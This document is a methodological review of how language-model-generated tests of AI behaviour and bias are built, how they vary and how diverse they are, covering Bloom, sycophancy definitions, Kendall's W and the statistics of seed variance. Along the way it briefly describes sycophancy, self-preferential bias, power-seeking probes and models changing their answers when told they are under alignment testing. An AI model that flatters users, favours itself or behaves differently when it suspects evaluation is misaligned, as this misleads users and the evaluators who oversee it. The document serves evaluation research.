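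*BiasTestGPT* (Kocielnik, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023), the best-documented early attempt to generate bias tests with a language model, leaves most of the choice of stereotypes to people. A user enters two social groups, such as men and women, and two sets of attributes, such as science and art. ChatGPT writes a sentence that contains a group word and an attribute word, such as "he" and "science", then a second version with the group swapped. The test records which version the model being tested assigns a higher probability. Over many sentences, a model without a preference should assign the stereotyped version the higher probability about half the time.

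Thirteen of the 17 bias definitions in their dataset came from earlier research. The researchers developed the other four, all about health, partly by prompting ChatGPT. Those four are more vulnerable to the circular problem, because ChatGPT could only generate stereotypes it could already identify.

Before researchers used language models to generate items, they mostly filled in fixed templates such as "[group] is [attribute]". Templates let the developer fully control who appears and what assumptions the sentences contain, but the sentences are short and stilted. The ChatGPT sentences averaged about 16 words, compared with 3.5 for the templates, and used a much wider vocabulary.

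The two kinds of sentence agreed only moderately about which biases were strongest (a correlation of 0.39) and which of ten models were most biased (0.45). The generated sentences gave somewhat higher estimates of bias on average, which Kocielnik and colleagues treat as a sign that these sentences detect bias better. But a higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, and nobody knows the true amount of bias in these models.

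In a check of about 1,500 generated sentences, nearly 7% used a word in the wrong sense, such as "drama" with no connection to the theatre, and 5% had no real link between the group and the attribute. About 62% of the generated sentences were positive in tone, compared with 38% of the templates. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this difference to ChatGPT's training to avoid toxic language. A generator that produces few negative statements about people is poorly suited to writing sentences that would reveal prejudice. Kocielnik and colleagues also acknowledge that ChatGPT's political leanings may affect the test.

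### Setting quotas

Telling the generator what mix to produce has worked badly as a remedy for skewed sets. When Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider how common each disease was in different groups, the mix of patients hardly changed. When they asked it to avoid bias, it wrote too many women and Black patients for every disease, whatever the real figures were.

Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, tried again with five newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They instructed each model to assign race according to US disease statistics. All five models' assignments still differed significantly from those statistics for all ten diseases, even though there were only 100 cases per disease. This isn't very surprising, because a model that writes one case at a time has no record of the previous cases. To match the statistics, it would have to choose at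 random with the right odds.

A program can easily do this by drawing each person's details from the chosen distribution and giving them to the generator, which writes the rest. Yu and colleagues similarly assigned each article a continent at random. The resulting locations were fairly evenly spread in a sample of 100 articles they labelled by hand.

The quota has to cover every detail that could affect the target's answer. In the loan example, it must set the incomes within each group as well as the number of applicants. Setting them requires data on how traits occur together, and Li and colleagues note that the census often publishes each trait separately. Drawing the traits independently can produce someone who earns $500,000 a year but can't afford health insurance. A model can also still bias any details the quota doesn't set, as happened with their personas.

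### Should items mirror the population or balance the groups?

A developer who sets quotas must also choose a target distribution, and researchers disagree about what it should be. The medical studies use real prevalence as the standard and count any departure from it as misrepresentation. Yu and colleagues aimed for an equal share of articles about each continent, even though the real New York Times articles were also mostly about North America.

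A test that mirrors the population estimates how well the model will work for its users as a whole, but it includes few people from small groups. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, so that a 1,000-item test has 100 items about them. If the model gets half of those items right, the standard error for that group is 5 percentage points. With 500 items about the group, it would be 2.2 points, making unequal treatment much easier to detect.

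For simple headcounts, the developer can get most of both advantages by writing the same number of items for each group and weighting the scores by population. In the same example, the standard error of the overall score rises only from 1.6 to 2.0 points. This seems better than either side's default, provided the developer publishes each group's score as well as the weighted total.

Weighting still requires choosing a population. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 that they taught medicine in Canada, it wrote more white patients for most diseases, although their paper describes Canada as more racially diverse than the US. Official figures can also be wrong. If doctors overlook heart disease in women, the records will contain too few female patients, and so will a test that matches them.

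Giving each region an equal share of the items can produce nonsense. One of Yu and colleagues' generated articles is about cuts in Japan's "federal budget", but Japan has no federal government. The region, Asia, was chosen at random, which works for most topics but not for the federal budget.

There may be no neutral mix of political questions. Equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing questions seem fair in a country with two large parties, but less so in one with six. Matching the mix to public opinion would leave very little space for unpopular views, which a test of fairness may need to include.

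### Asking the people described

Reviewers from the groups described in the items could notice things that the generator and the developer would miss, but the evidence for this is thin. Kocielnik and colleagues had eight people try their tool, mostly with backgrounds in medicine or social science. One of them realised from the test sentences that calling a Black person "articulate" can be a form of bias, although the word is a compliment. Some felt uncomfortable describing stereotypes about groups they didn't belong to, which is a practical reason to recruit people who do. But the study didn't select participants because they belonged to those groups, or measure whether their comments improved the test.

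Reviewers would also need counts, such as how many patients come from each group, what incomes the applicants have and which way the questions lean. A single case of a Black woman with sarcoidosis is not wrong in itself, and Zack and colleagues doubt that even clinicians could identify a model's bias from individual cases.

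## How much does the wording of the instructions change the evaluation?

Rewording the seed instructions changes the items the generator writes. Rewording a finished item may also change how the model being tested responds, even though the task stays the same. Model-written tests are exposed to both effects because the seed instructions also influence how the generator phrases each item.

### From a definition to a score

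Take sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One developer might define it as giving up a correct answer because the user objects. The generator could then write a scenario in which the target says the capital of Australia is Canberra and the user insists it is Sydney. Another developer might define it as excessive approval of the user's conduct. The generator could then write about a user who walked out of a sister's wedding over the seating plan and asks whether that was reasonable.

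A target model could stand by its answer of Canberra and also tell the wedding guest that walking out was fine. It would score close to 0% on the first test and close to 100% on the second, and each developer would call its result the model's sycophancy rate.

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case among published tests in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* SycEval, which measures whether models give in to factual objections, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, which measures excessive approval in personal matters, ranks Gemini as the least. The definitions may not explain the whole reversal, because Gemini is a family of models and the two tests also differ in other ways.

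Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about which behaviours count. Most recognized flattery as sycophantic, for example, but not softened criticism. *Syco-bench* tests four versions of the behaviour separately: siding with the user in an argument, adopting the user's opinions, preferring ideas attributed to the user, and playing along with delusions. According to *PARROT* (2025), the correlations between these tests are below 0.3, so a developer who tested for only one of the four would learn little about the other three.

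### How closely generators follow the seed

Few studies change only the generator's instructions and measure the effect on the test. The slant of Bloom's political questions changed with the setup, and new prompts changed how many of the generated CondaQA and DROP questions were valid. *Ask-E* (2026) tests whether models can write questions of a requested difficulty, measured by how often a small solver model fails them. When asked for harder questions, frontier generators wrote substantially harder ones, while weaker generators' questions hardly changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five models, hit the requested difficulty range in only 44.9% of sessions.

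*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) earlier found that specifying a difficulty level made little difference. If generators follow instructions more closely as they improve, the exact wording of the seed will matter more.

The best wording also depends on the generator. In *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models*, Rathnayake, Shahin and Abaei (2026) had three older models write software test scenarios for 500 features. GPT-4 did best without examples, Gemini with examples, and Claude 3 with an instruction to reason step by step. All three wrote good scenarios from detailed requirements and poor ones from a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted. The study measured the quality of the scenarios but not how changes to the prompt affected the results of testing with them.

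### Bloom's experiments on self-preferential bias

Gupta and colleagues measured the effect on the score. They used Bloom to test four Claude models for *self-preferential bias*, which means favouring an option connected to oneself when supposed to judge neutrally. They then changed one part of the setup at a time.

The few-shot examples presented several pieces of work, labelled one as the target model's own, and asked the target to choose the best. Without examples, the generator (Claude Opus 4.1) tended to write subtler tests. It might ask the target to rank three anonymous research abstracts, one describing a training method similar to Claude's, or three programs, one written in Claude's style. Bloom's standard instructions tell the generator not to fixate on the examples, but a single example still raised the elicitation rate, and each further example of the same kind raised it by less.

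Gupta and colleagues consider both formats valid, but the labelled format seems to test favouritism towards a name, while the anonymous one seems to test a preference for familiar work. A model could have that preference without realizing whose work it was. The definition in the seed covers only models that "knowingly" favour themselves, so the anonymous format arguably fits it less well.

The number of options also matters, as it did in Anthropic's 2022 questions, because Gupta and colleagues counted every choice of the target's option as bias, whatever the reason.

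The next table shows how much each change affected the ranking of the four models. The evaluator is the model that runs Bloom's stages.

| What changed | Settings | Kendall's W | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | 0 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Maximum conversation length | 1, 2, 5 or 10 turns | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Evaluator's reasoning effort | Four levels | 0.38 | 0.21 |

### What Kendall's W can show

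Kendall's W measures agreement among several rankings. It is 1 if they are all identical and 0 if every model has the same total of ranks. For $m$ rankings of $n$ models,

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)},$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total.

Suppose three versions of a test rank models A, B, C and D as 1234, 1324 and 2134. The rank totals are 4, 6, 8 and 12, with an average of 7.5. The squared differences are 12.25, 2.25, 0.25 and 20.25, so $S=35$ and

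$$W=\frac{12\times 35}{9\times 60}=0.78.$$

The p-value is the probability of a W at least this high if the rankings were unrelated. A standard approximation compares $m(n-1)W$ with a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, and it reproduces all three p-values in the table. It gives 0.07 for the example, so three rankings of four models can look very similar without being statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

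Only the result for few-shot examples passes that threshold, though the one for conversation length just misses it. The W of 0.38 for reasoning effort is barely evidence of agreement, since four unrelated rankings have an average W of 0.25. With so few models and settings, the gap between 0.38 and the 0.63 for conversation length could well be chance, so it isn't good evidence that reasoning effort disturbs the ranking more.

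The higher values are also weak evidence of agreement about the other three models, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration. If one of four models always comes last and the other three are in random order, five rankings have an average W of 0.68. The observed value of 0.66 is close to that average.

If one model always ranked last and there were no ties, W would be at least 0.6. With a W of 0.38, Sonnet 4.5 probably wasn't last at every level of reasoning effort. This is a small inconsistency with a chart caption, which says it had the lowest rate in all configurations. The experiments support the claim that Sonnet 4.5 is usually the least biased of the four, but they don't support any particular order for the other three.

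### Changing the model that runs the scenarios

In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios the same and changed the model that played the user. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 50 scenarios for each of three odd behaviours the researchers had instructed targets to show. Four models then each played the user in these scenarios, and Opus 4.1 judged all the conversations.

One of the behaviours was becoming more and more cheerful as a conversation continued. The instructed model scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary one on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, but about 6 points higher when the other three models did. A developer who used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the behaviour was almost absent. Saving the scenarios doesn't keep what the target reads constant, because a scenario is only a plan for a conversation.

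### Rewording the items themselves

Research on the second kind of sensitivity is older. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that formatting changes that kept a question's meaning the same could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 different templates. On a science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when responses were scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. When a judge instead checked whether the response meant the same as the correct answer, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. For the four open models, the average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

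Average scores can stay stable while individual answers change. When people checked a sample of the responses, 27% of the questions had answers that were right with some templates and wrong with others. These changes mostly cancelled out over a whole test, but they might not in a set of 50 scenarios.

More recent measurements on ability tests also find modest effects. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, tested 15 models with more and less specific prompts. A typical model's score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. The strong and weak models stayed apart, but those in the middle scored so similarly that tiny changes moved them several places in the ranking. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that the choice among three prompting strategies explained little of the variance compared with other sources.

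Tests of behaviour seem to be more sensitive to wording. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items on leading models from February 2026. Models appeared 19.6 points less sycophantic and 4.8 points less biased in the open-ended version. A program read the multiple-choice answers and a judge graded the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect the whole procedure, not just the wording.

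A single added sentence can also change the results. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) added "You are tested for alignment with human values" before scenarios about the use of force. This changed both the models' answers and which considerations influenced them. If a generator's items sound like a test, they could have a similar effect without the developer noticing.

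Wording can even reverse a finding. SycEval reported that models give in more often when the user objects before the model has answered than afterwards. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that among SycEval's milder objections, only the early version named a specific answer, right or wrong. They wrote a late version that also named an answer. Naming an answer made models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. When both versions named one, three of the five model setups gave in more to late objections, the opposite of SycEval's result. These were small open models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading ones, but the flaw is in the templates and affects every model tested with them.

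Moving an instruction about the answer format from the objection to the question made one small model give in to the objection 19 percentage points more often and another 8 points less often, on the same 36 items. The instruction's wording also differed slightly between the two positions. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, no single correction could fix both.

Some rewordings change the user's mood but not the facts. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) presented the same situations to nine open models in eight ways. Models were often more sycophantic when the user asked for reassurance or sounded distressed, and tended to be less sycophantic when the prompt asked for an independent judgment. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites similar experiments in which models were more sycophantic when the user wrote a statement instead of a question. A sycophancy test should include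 such responses to tone in what it measures, but the test's designers need to choose the tone of the items deliberately. A seed that asks for "realistic, emotional users" will probably give a higher sycophancy score than one that asks for "realistic users".

Rewording the judge's instructions can also change how models rank. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, on a reading test, models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts. The ranking never changed on MT-Bench, a set of chat tasks.

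### Why more items don't help

A target's score on a generated test varies for three reasons. A different seed would have led to different items, the same seed could have produced other items, and the target could have answered the same items differently. With $k$ seeds, $n$ items per seed and $r$ runs of each item, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{kn}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{knr}.$$

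If a developer keeps generating items from one seed, the second and third terms shrink towards zero, but the first doesn't change because it doesn't include the number of items, $n$.

In an invented example, a target shows the behaviour about 30% of the time, and its true rate varies across wordings of the seed with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points ($\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}=0.0064$). The item variance is 0.14 and the run variance is 0.06.

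| Seeds | Items per seed | Runs per item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 9.2 points |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 8.9 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 8.1 points |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 2.9 points |

A hundred items spread over ten seeds give a more precise result than a thousand items from one seed.

The real seed variance is rarely known, but *EvalDetectBench* (2026) hints at its size by varying one part of the seed, the generator. Six models each wrote transcripts of ordinary use, and all six then judged how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The choice of generator explained 11.25% of the variance in the judgments. If the seed explained the same share of the variance in a behavioural test with more than about eight items, it would contribute more error than the other two sources combined.

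Error bars usually leave out the variation that comes from the wording of the instructions. Gupta and colleagues generated three sets for each model and behaviour, but all from the same seed, so the spread between them reflects only variation in items and runs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes the same point about language models that grade learners' writing, where agreement between repeated runs supports conclusions only about the one prompt and model used.

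Repeated runs are still useful for close comparisons. In *Beyond the Singular* (2025), one small model consistently beat another when each answered every question several times, but a single run had a 20% chance of reversing the ranking. Adding more runs soon stops helping, though. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that 59% to 95% of the variance on a coding benchmark came from differences between tasks, which repetition can't reduce. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 Bloom scenarios five times and found that results varied most for scenarios that elicited the behaviour only some of the time, so repeats are most useful there.

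When two targets take the same test, part of the seed's effect cancels out. A seed that makes every target look 10 points more sycophantic doesn't change their order. But a seed can also shift one target's score more than the other's. This interaction doesn't cancel out, and adding more items doesn't reduce it either.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the equivalent effect for judges, using 350,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, two judges scoring 30 items were as reliable as one judge scoring 77. One judge could not reach a slightly higher level of reliability with any number of items. This limit almost disappeared when judges compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time, so its size depends on the judging method. The same algebra applies to seeds, but nobody has shown that seeds have an equally large effect.

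### Publishing, averaging, freezing and rewording

Publishing the seed takes little effort and lets others repeat the test. Gupta and colleagues published theirs, and Meridian Labs advises users of *Petri Bloom*, another version of the tool, to cite results with the full seed. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) lists by number the seed instructions the researchers used from the 181 in Petri, a related auditing tool.

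A developer who tries ten seeds and publishes the one with the most striking result will exaggerate the behaviour, even without meaning to. Readers can't tell from one published seed how many others the developer tried. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) illustrates the risk with embedding models, which convert text into numbers. The leaderboard changed noticeably when one model had its best prompt and the others kept their defaults. Developers should therefore choose their seeds before testing or publish the results for all of them.

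Averaging over several seeds is the only one of these remedies that reduces the seed's share of the error. It doesn't have to take more items, as the table shows, but somebody has to write the extra seeds. Making them by swapping a few synonyms would probably understate how much the score can vary, so it would be better for several people to write the definition independently and to vary the examples and the generator as well. The definitions must still describe the same behaviour. Averaging the Canberra test with the wedding test would give a sycophancy rate of about 50%, which doesn't describe the target in either situation.

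Freezing the items makes the test static. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) did this with 200 generated queries per behaviour. Differences between targets then can't come from different items, but any slant from the seed becomes permanent, and later models may be trained on the items. Bloom can completely freeze only single-turn tests.

Developers can also reword the seed or the items and check whether they still reach the same conclusion. A change in score from 30% to 35% may not matter, but a reversed ranking does. Asking a model to paraphrase everything freely isn't a good check, because *Say It Another Way* (2025) found that uncontrolled paraphrases could hide or even reverse effects that appeared when the researchers changed one kind of wording at a time. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues recommend checking whether every version of a sycophancy item names an answer, and where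 the format instruction appears. They also recommend reporting separate figures for cases where the user pushes the model towards a wrong answer and cases where the user pushes it towards a right one.

The Bloom researchers argue that changing scenarios are also a strength, because developers can generate more complex and realistic ones as models improve. A generator given no examples may also elicit the behaviour in a way the developer hadn't considered, as happened with the anonymous abstracts.

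Fresh scenarios can help show whether a behaviour is real. Sonnet 4.5's low self-preference is more believable because it appeared in nearly every version of the test than it would be if it came from one fixed list. It also matched the ranking from Anthropic's earlier evaluation, but this is weaker support because the few-shot examples imitated that evaluation. Fresh scenarios are less suitable for detecting a small change between two versions of a model. To detect one, a developer can test both versions on the same saved set of single-turn items and also run a newly generated set. If the new version improves only on the saved items, it may have learned those items rather than changed its behaviour.

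## Why do generated items resemble one another, and what does the test then miss?

A newly generated set of items can repeat most of the previous set. If a developer asks for a thousand items about power-seeking, a few hundred may be offers of promotion with different job titles. Each of these items can be valid and have the correct answer key, but the set still covers few of the relevant cases, and its score is less precise than a thousand answers would suggest.

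### Where the repetition comes from

A generator that writes one item per call starts from the same instructions every time and has no record of earlier calls. It therefore repeats itself more readily than a person, who remembers earlier items and gets bored. If each call has a 5% chance of producing an item that involves an offer of promotion, a thousand calls will produce about 50 such items. Anthropic's 2022 pipeline generated questions this way, and some of them appear ten or more times.

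Language models are also bad at choosing at random. In one case from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model gave the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the distribution it should have followed. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that responses to open-ended prompts stayed similar even at high temperatures. They attribute part of this to the chat template, the fixed markers that indicate whose turn it is.

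Few-shot examples narrow the range further, because the generator copies their subject and structure as well as their format. In a 2024 re-examination of Anthropic's questions, researchers wrote ten examples for power-seeking and showed the generator a random five per batch. There are 252 possible combinations, but the generator still has only ten situations to imitate. One example offered the target leadership of a committee editing a new version of the Bible, and a generator that imitates it will write about more committees.

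Training makes typical items more likely still. A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people give higher ratings to familiar text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the rating of a response $y$ as

$$\text{rating}=q(y)+\alpha\log p(y)+\text{noise},$$

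where $q(y)$ is the response's real quality and $p(y)$ is the probability that the base model gives it. If $\alpha$ is positive, familiar text gets a bonus. To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public set of human ratings. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

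Preference training usually rewards high ratings and penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, with a penalty of strength $\beta$. The best policy under those two pressures is

$$p_{\text{trained}}(y)\propto p(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{q(y)/\beta},\quad\text{where }\gamma=1+\alpha/\beta.$$

Equally good responses have the same exponential factor, so training raises each one's probability to the power $\gamma$ and rescales. Suppose a base model would write 50% of its power-seeking items about promotions, 30% about budgets and 20% about copied passwords. After training with $\gamma=3$, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%.

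The evidence is better for the direction of this effect than for its size. Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the likelihood per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the likelihood of a whole response, so their estimates don't give a value for $\gamma$. Raters may also have had good reason to prefer the plainer of two equally correct responses, since the two can still differ in quality.

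Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation either. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from one family of models at each stage of training, on a scale where 100% means no similarity. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after training on sample responses and to 10.8% after preference training, so about 70% of the loss came before preference training. *PRISM* (2026) still describes trained models whose repeated samples return to the same few ideas, although *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that models can also err by varying too much.

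### How similar are the outputs?

The best-known measurements come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto, 50 times each. It compared the responses' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and close to 0 when two texts have nothing in common. In 79% of cases, the 50 responses from one model to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

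Two responses with a similarity of 0.8 are often not near-copies. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed responses shared by the first team. Responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extreme. For a fairer comparison, they picked pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8.

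The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured still pass 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess repetition remains. It is unknown whether people would repeat themselves less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses in a small pilot, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 recent models write 750 metaphors about time, and another model labelled what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. The next most common comparison, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, and many others appeared only a few times. Some responses offered several metaphors, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. A developer who asks a model for scenarios can expect a similar pattern, with one scenario appearing often and many others rarely. The model can produce the rare scenarios, so better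 instructions may bring them out.

There is less evidence about test items than about mottos and metaphors. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 35 questions each across five broad categories, such as reasoning and current events. They audited the 420 unfiltered questions and found little copying from existing benchmarks but substantial repetition and paraphrase within the set. Using several generators therefore doesn't guarantee variety. A narrower request, say for items about power-seeking in hospitals, would presumably produce more repetition.

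### What the measures of variety count

The simplest check is to count duplicates. Exact matching finds copies, and word-overlap scores find light rewordings. Neither would detect that "Would you accept the post of regional director?" and "The board wants you to run the northern division" are practically the same item.

Embedding similarity would probably catch that pair, but it doesn't separate subject, format and meaning. An item about taking over a budget and one about copying passwords may score as near-duplicates because both are two-option questions to a hospital scheduler. Averaging similarity over all pairs also can't show whether the items form a few tight clusters or one loose group.

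The *Vendi score* turns similarities into something like a count of different kinds. For $n$ items, the developer puts all the pairwise similarities in an $n\times n$ matrix $K$, with 1s on the diagonal, and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, which add up to 1. The score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

Fifty identical items score 1, and fifty with no similarity score 50. Ten unrelated scenarios copied five times each score 10, as they should.

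With real embeddings, the Vendi score undercounts distinct ideas, because even different ideas on one subject have a high similarity. If fifty items each express a different idea and every pair has a similarity of 0.70, one eigenvalue is 0.706 and the other 49 are each 0.006, which gives a Vendi score of only 5.8. The score is still useful for comparing two sets embedded in the same way, but it is not a literal count of scenarios.

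The 2024 re-examination introduced two further measures and warned that its researchers weren't confident in either. *Normalized Volume Ratio* (NVR) compares the volume of the smallest box containing all the embeddings with that of the whole space, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. The box's size depends only on the most extreme points, so two very different items could determine it even if the other 178 in a set of 180 were copies of one of them.

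*Embedding Diversity Entropy* (EDE) measures how evenly the items spread out in different directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance that lies along direction $i$, and the embeddings have $d$ dimensions, then

$$\text{EDE}=-\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\log p_i.$$

The formula uses only shares, so EDE would stay the same if every difference between items shrank to a hundredth of its size. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same problem with *effective rank*, the exponential of the same entropy. Metaphors about time were among the most tightly bunched of their 12 topics, yet they had the second-highest effective rank, because the small differences between one river metaphor and another pointed in many directions.

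On the replacement questions, NVR was on average 2.9% higher than on the 2022 questions and EDE was 1% lower, with gains in some categories and losses in others. This is disappointing, since the pipeline had used large batches and 15 framing instructions to add variety. But EDE had little room to rise. With about 180 items per category, the variance can lie along at most 179 directions, so if the embeddings had 1,024 dimensions (as in the same researchers' clustering experiment), EDE could not exceed 0.75, and most values were already about 0.65.

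The old questions may also have had an unfair advantage, because gibberish, stray tags and irregular headings all increase the distance between embeddings. None of these measures distinguishes that kind of variety from the variety that new situations add.

### What repetition costs in precision

Suppose a test has $n$ items in groups of $m$, where each group consists of versions of one scenario. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a target's results on two versions of the same scenario. If a single result has variance $\sigma^2$, the total for a group has variance $m\sigma^2[1+(m-1)\rho]$, compared with $m\sigma^2$ for independent items. The effective sample size is therefore

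$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If fifty items consist of five versions each of ten scenarios, with a correlation of 0.5 within each scenario, the formula gives 50/3, so they carry about as much information as 17 independent items. For a target that scores 50%, the standard error rises from 7.1 to 12.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval widens from 36–64% to 26–74%.

Writing more versions of each scenario hardly helps. With ten scenarios and the same correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 10/0.5 = 20. A thousand items, with a hundred versions of each scenario, would be equivalent to 19.8 independent ones.

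The 0.5 is only an assumption, and text similarity can't replace a measured value of $\rho$. An undecided target may answer two nearly identical items differently, while a target that refuses every promotion always gives the same answer to two very different items. To estimate $\rho$, a developer has to compare how much results vary within a scenario with how much they vary between scenarios.

Gupta and colleagues ran five variations of each of ten Bloom scenarios. As with repeated runs of a single scenario, results varied least where the average score was very high or very low. This is partly because scores that average close to 1 or 10 on a ten-point scale cannot vary much.

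In most generated sets, nobody has recorded which items are versions of the same scenario, so error bars are usually calculated as if every item were independent. Margalit and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling individual questions, and they warn that this may make the intervals too narrow. Resampling whole groups of similar questions would fix the error bars, but the test would still miss any case that no item covers.

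### Ways to get more variety

Batch generation addresses the missing memory most directly. If the generator writes 40 items in one call, the first 39 are in its context when it writes the last. The next call doesn't include them, though, so it may begin with the same kinds of items. Batches can't grow indefinitely either. Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality falls when a model has to write too many responses at once.

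Their own remedy, *verbalized sampling*, asks for several responses along with the probability of each. The developer can also ask for unlikely responses only, for example those with a probability below 10%. The idea is that a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes gets a typical distribution, which covers much more. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests, judged by embeddings. People also rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

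| Task | One response per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list accounts for nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts more doubt on the value of the probabilities. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 77.6% of the possible answers with the original verbalized sampling prompt and 92.8% with a plain request for all the answers in one list. The gap was smaller for a small Llama model (89.3% and 92.4%). Zhang and colleagues had compared lists of only 5 to 20 responses per call, so the length of the list may matter more than the probabilities.

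They also had models write 1,000 competition maths questions with each method, and trained smaller models on each set. The smaller models averaged 36.1% on three maths tests with verbalized sampling, 34.3% with plain lists and 30.6% with one question per request. This supports using verbalized sampling to write training data, but nobody used the questions as a test.

A generator has less to choose when a program picks the attributes of each item from lists. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, tested in-car assistants this way. Their program picks a type of venue, a cuisine, a rating, a tone and perhaps a speech-recognition error, and the generator writes the request. The generator turned "bar", "Italian", a rating of 4 and a polite tone into "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". Rules remove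 combinations that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop. The program also looks up examples that match the chosen attributes, so the generator doesn't keep imitating the same few.

Eight attributes with five values each make 390,625 combinations, which would take over 20 days to test at five seconds each, so developers have to sample. A more serious limit is that attributes add variety only in the dimensions somebody listed. If the list for a power-seeking test covers the workplace, the resource and the person offering it, every item will contain an offer, so a model that takes control without being offered it would pass.

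Personas are a popular kind of attribute. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), adding simulated users made generated harmful comments more varied in vocabulary and less repetitive in wording with every generator tested. But a persona may change only the voice. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of the pooled metaphors rose from 44 to 120, while the effective number of distinct ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The instruction did cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify.

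*CoverSynth* (2026) combines attributes with personas to write test questions for document search. For all five document collections, its questions covered more combinations of attributes than existing test sets did. They were also spread much more evenly over personas, but the researchers measured this with the same list of personas used to write the questions, which favored CoverSynth.

Bloom's diversity setting lets the developer choose how many scenarios are new and how many are variations of others. Gupta and colleagues generated 50 conversations about delusional sycophancy (playing along with a user's delusions) at different settings. A judge that didn't know the setting rated the sets of conversations as more diverse at higher settings.

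So the setting works, but it can't add ideas that the generator can't produce. Even at the maximum, all 50 scenarios come from one model and one seed. A low setting is useful for finding out whether small changes in a scenario affect the target, and for estimating $\rho$. To estimate an elicitation rate, a developer should use a high setting.

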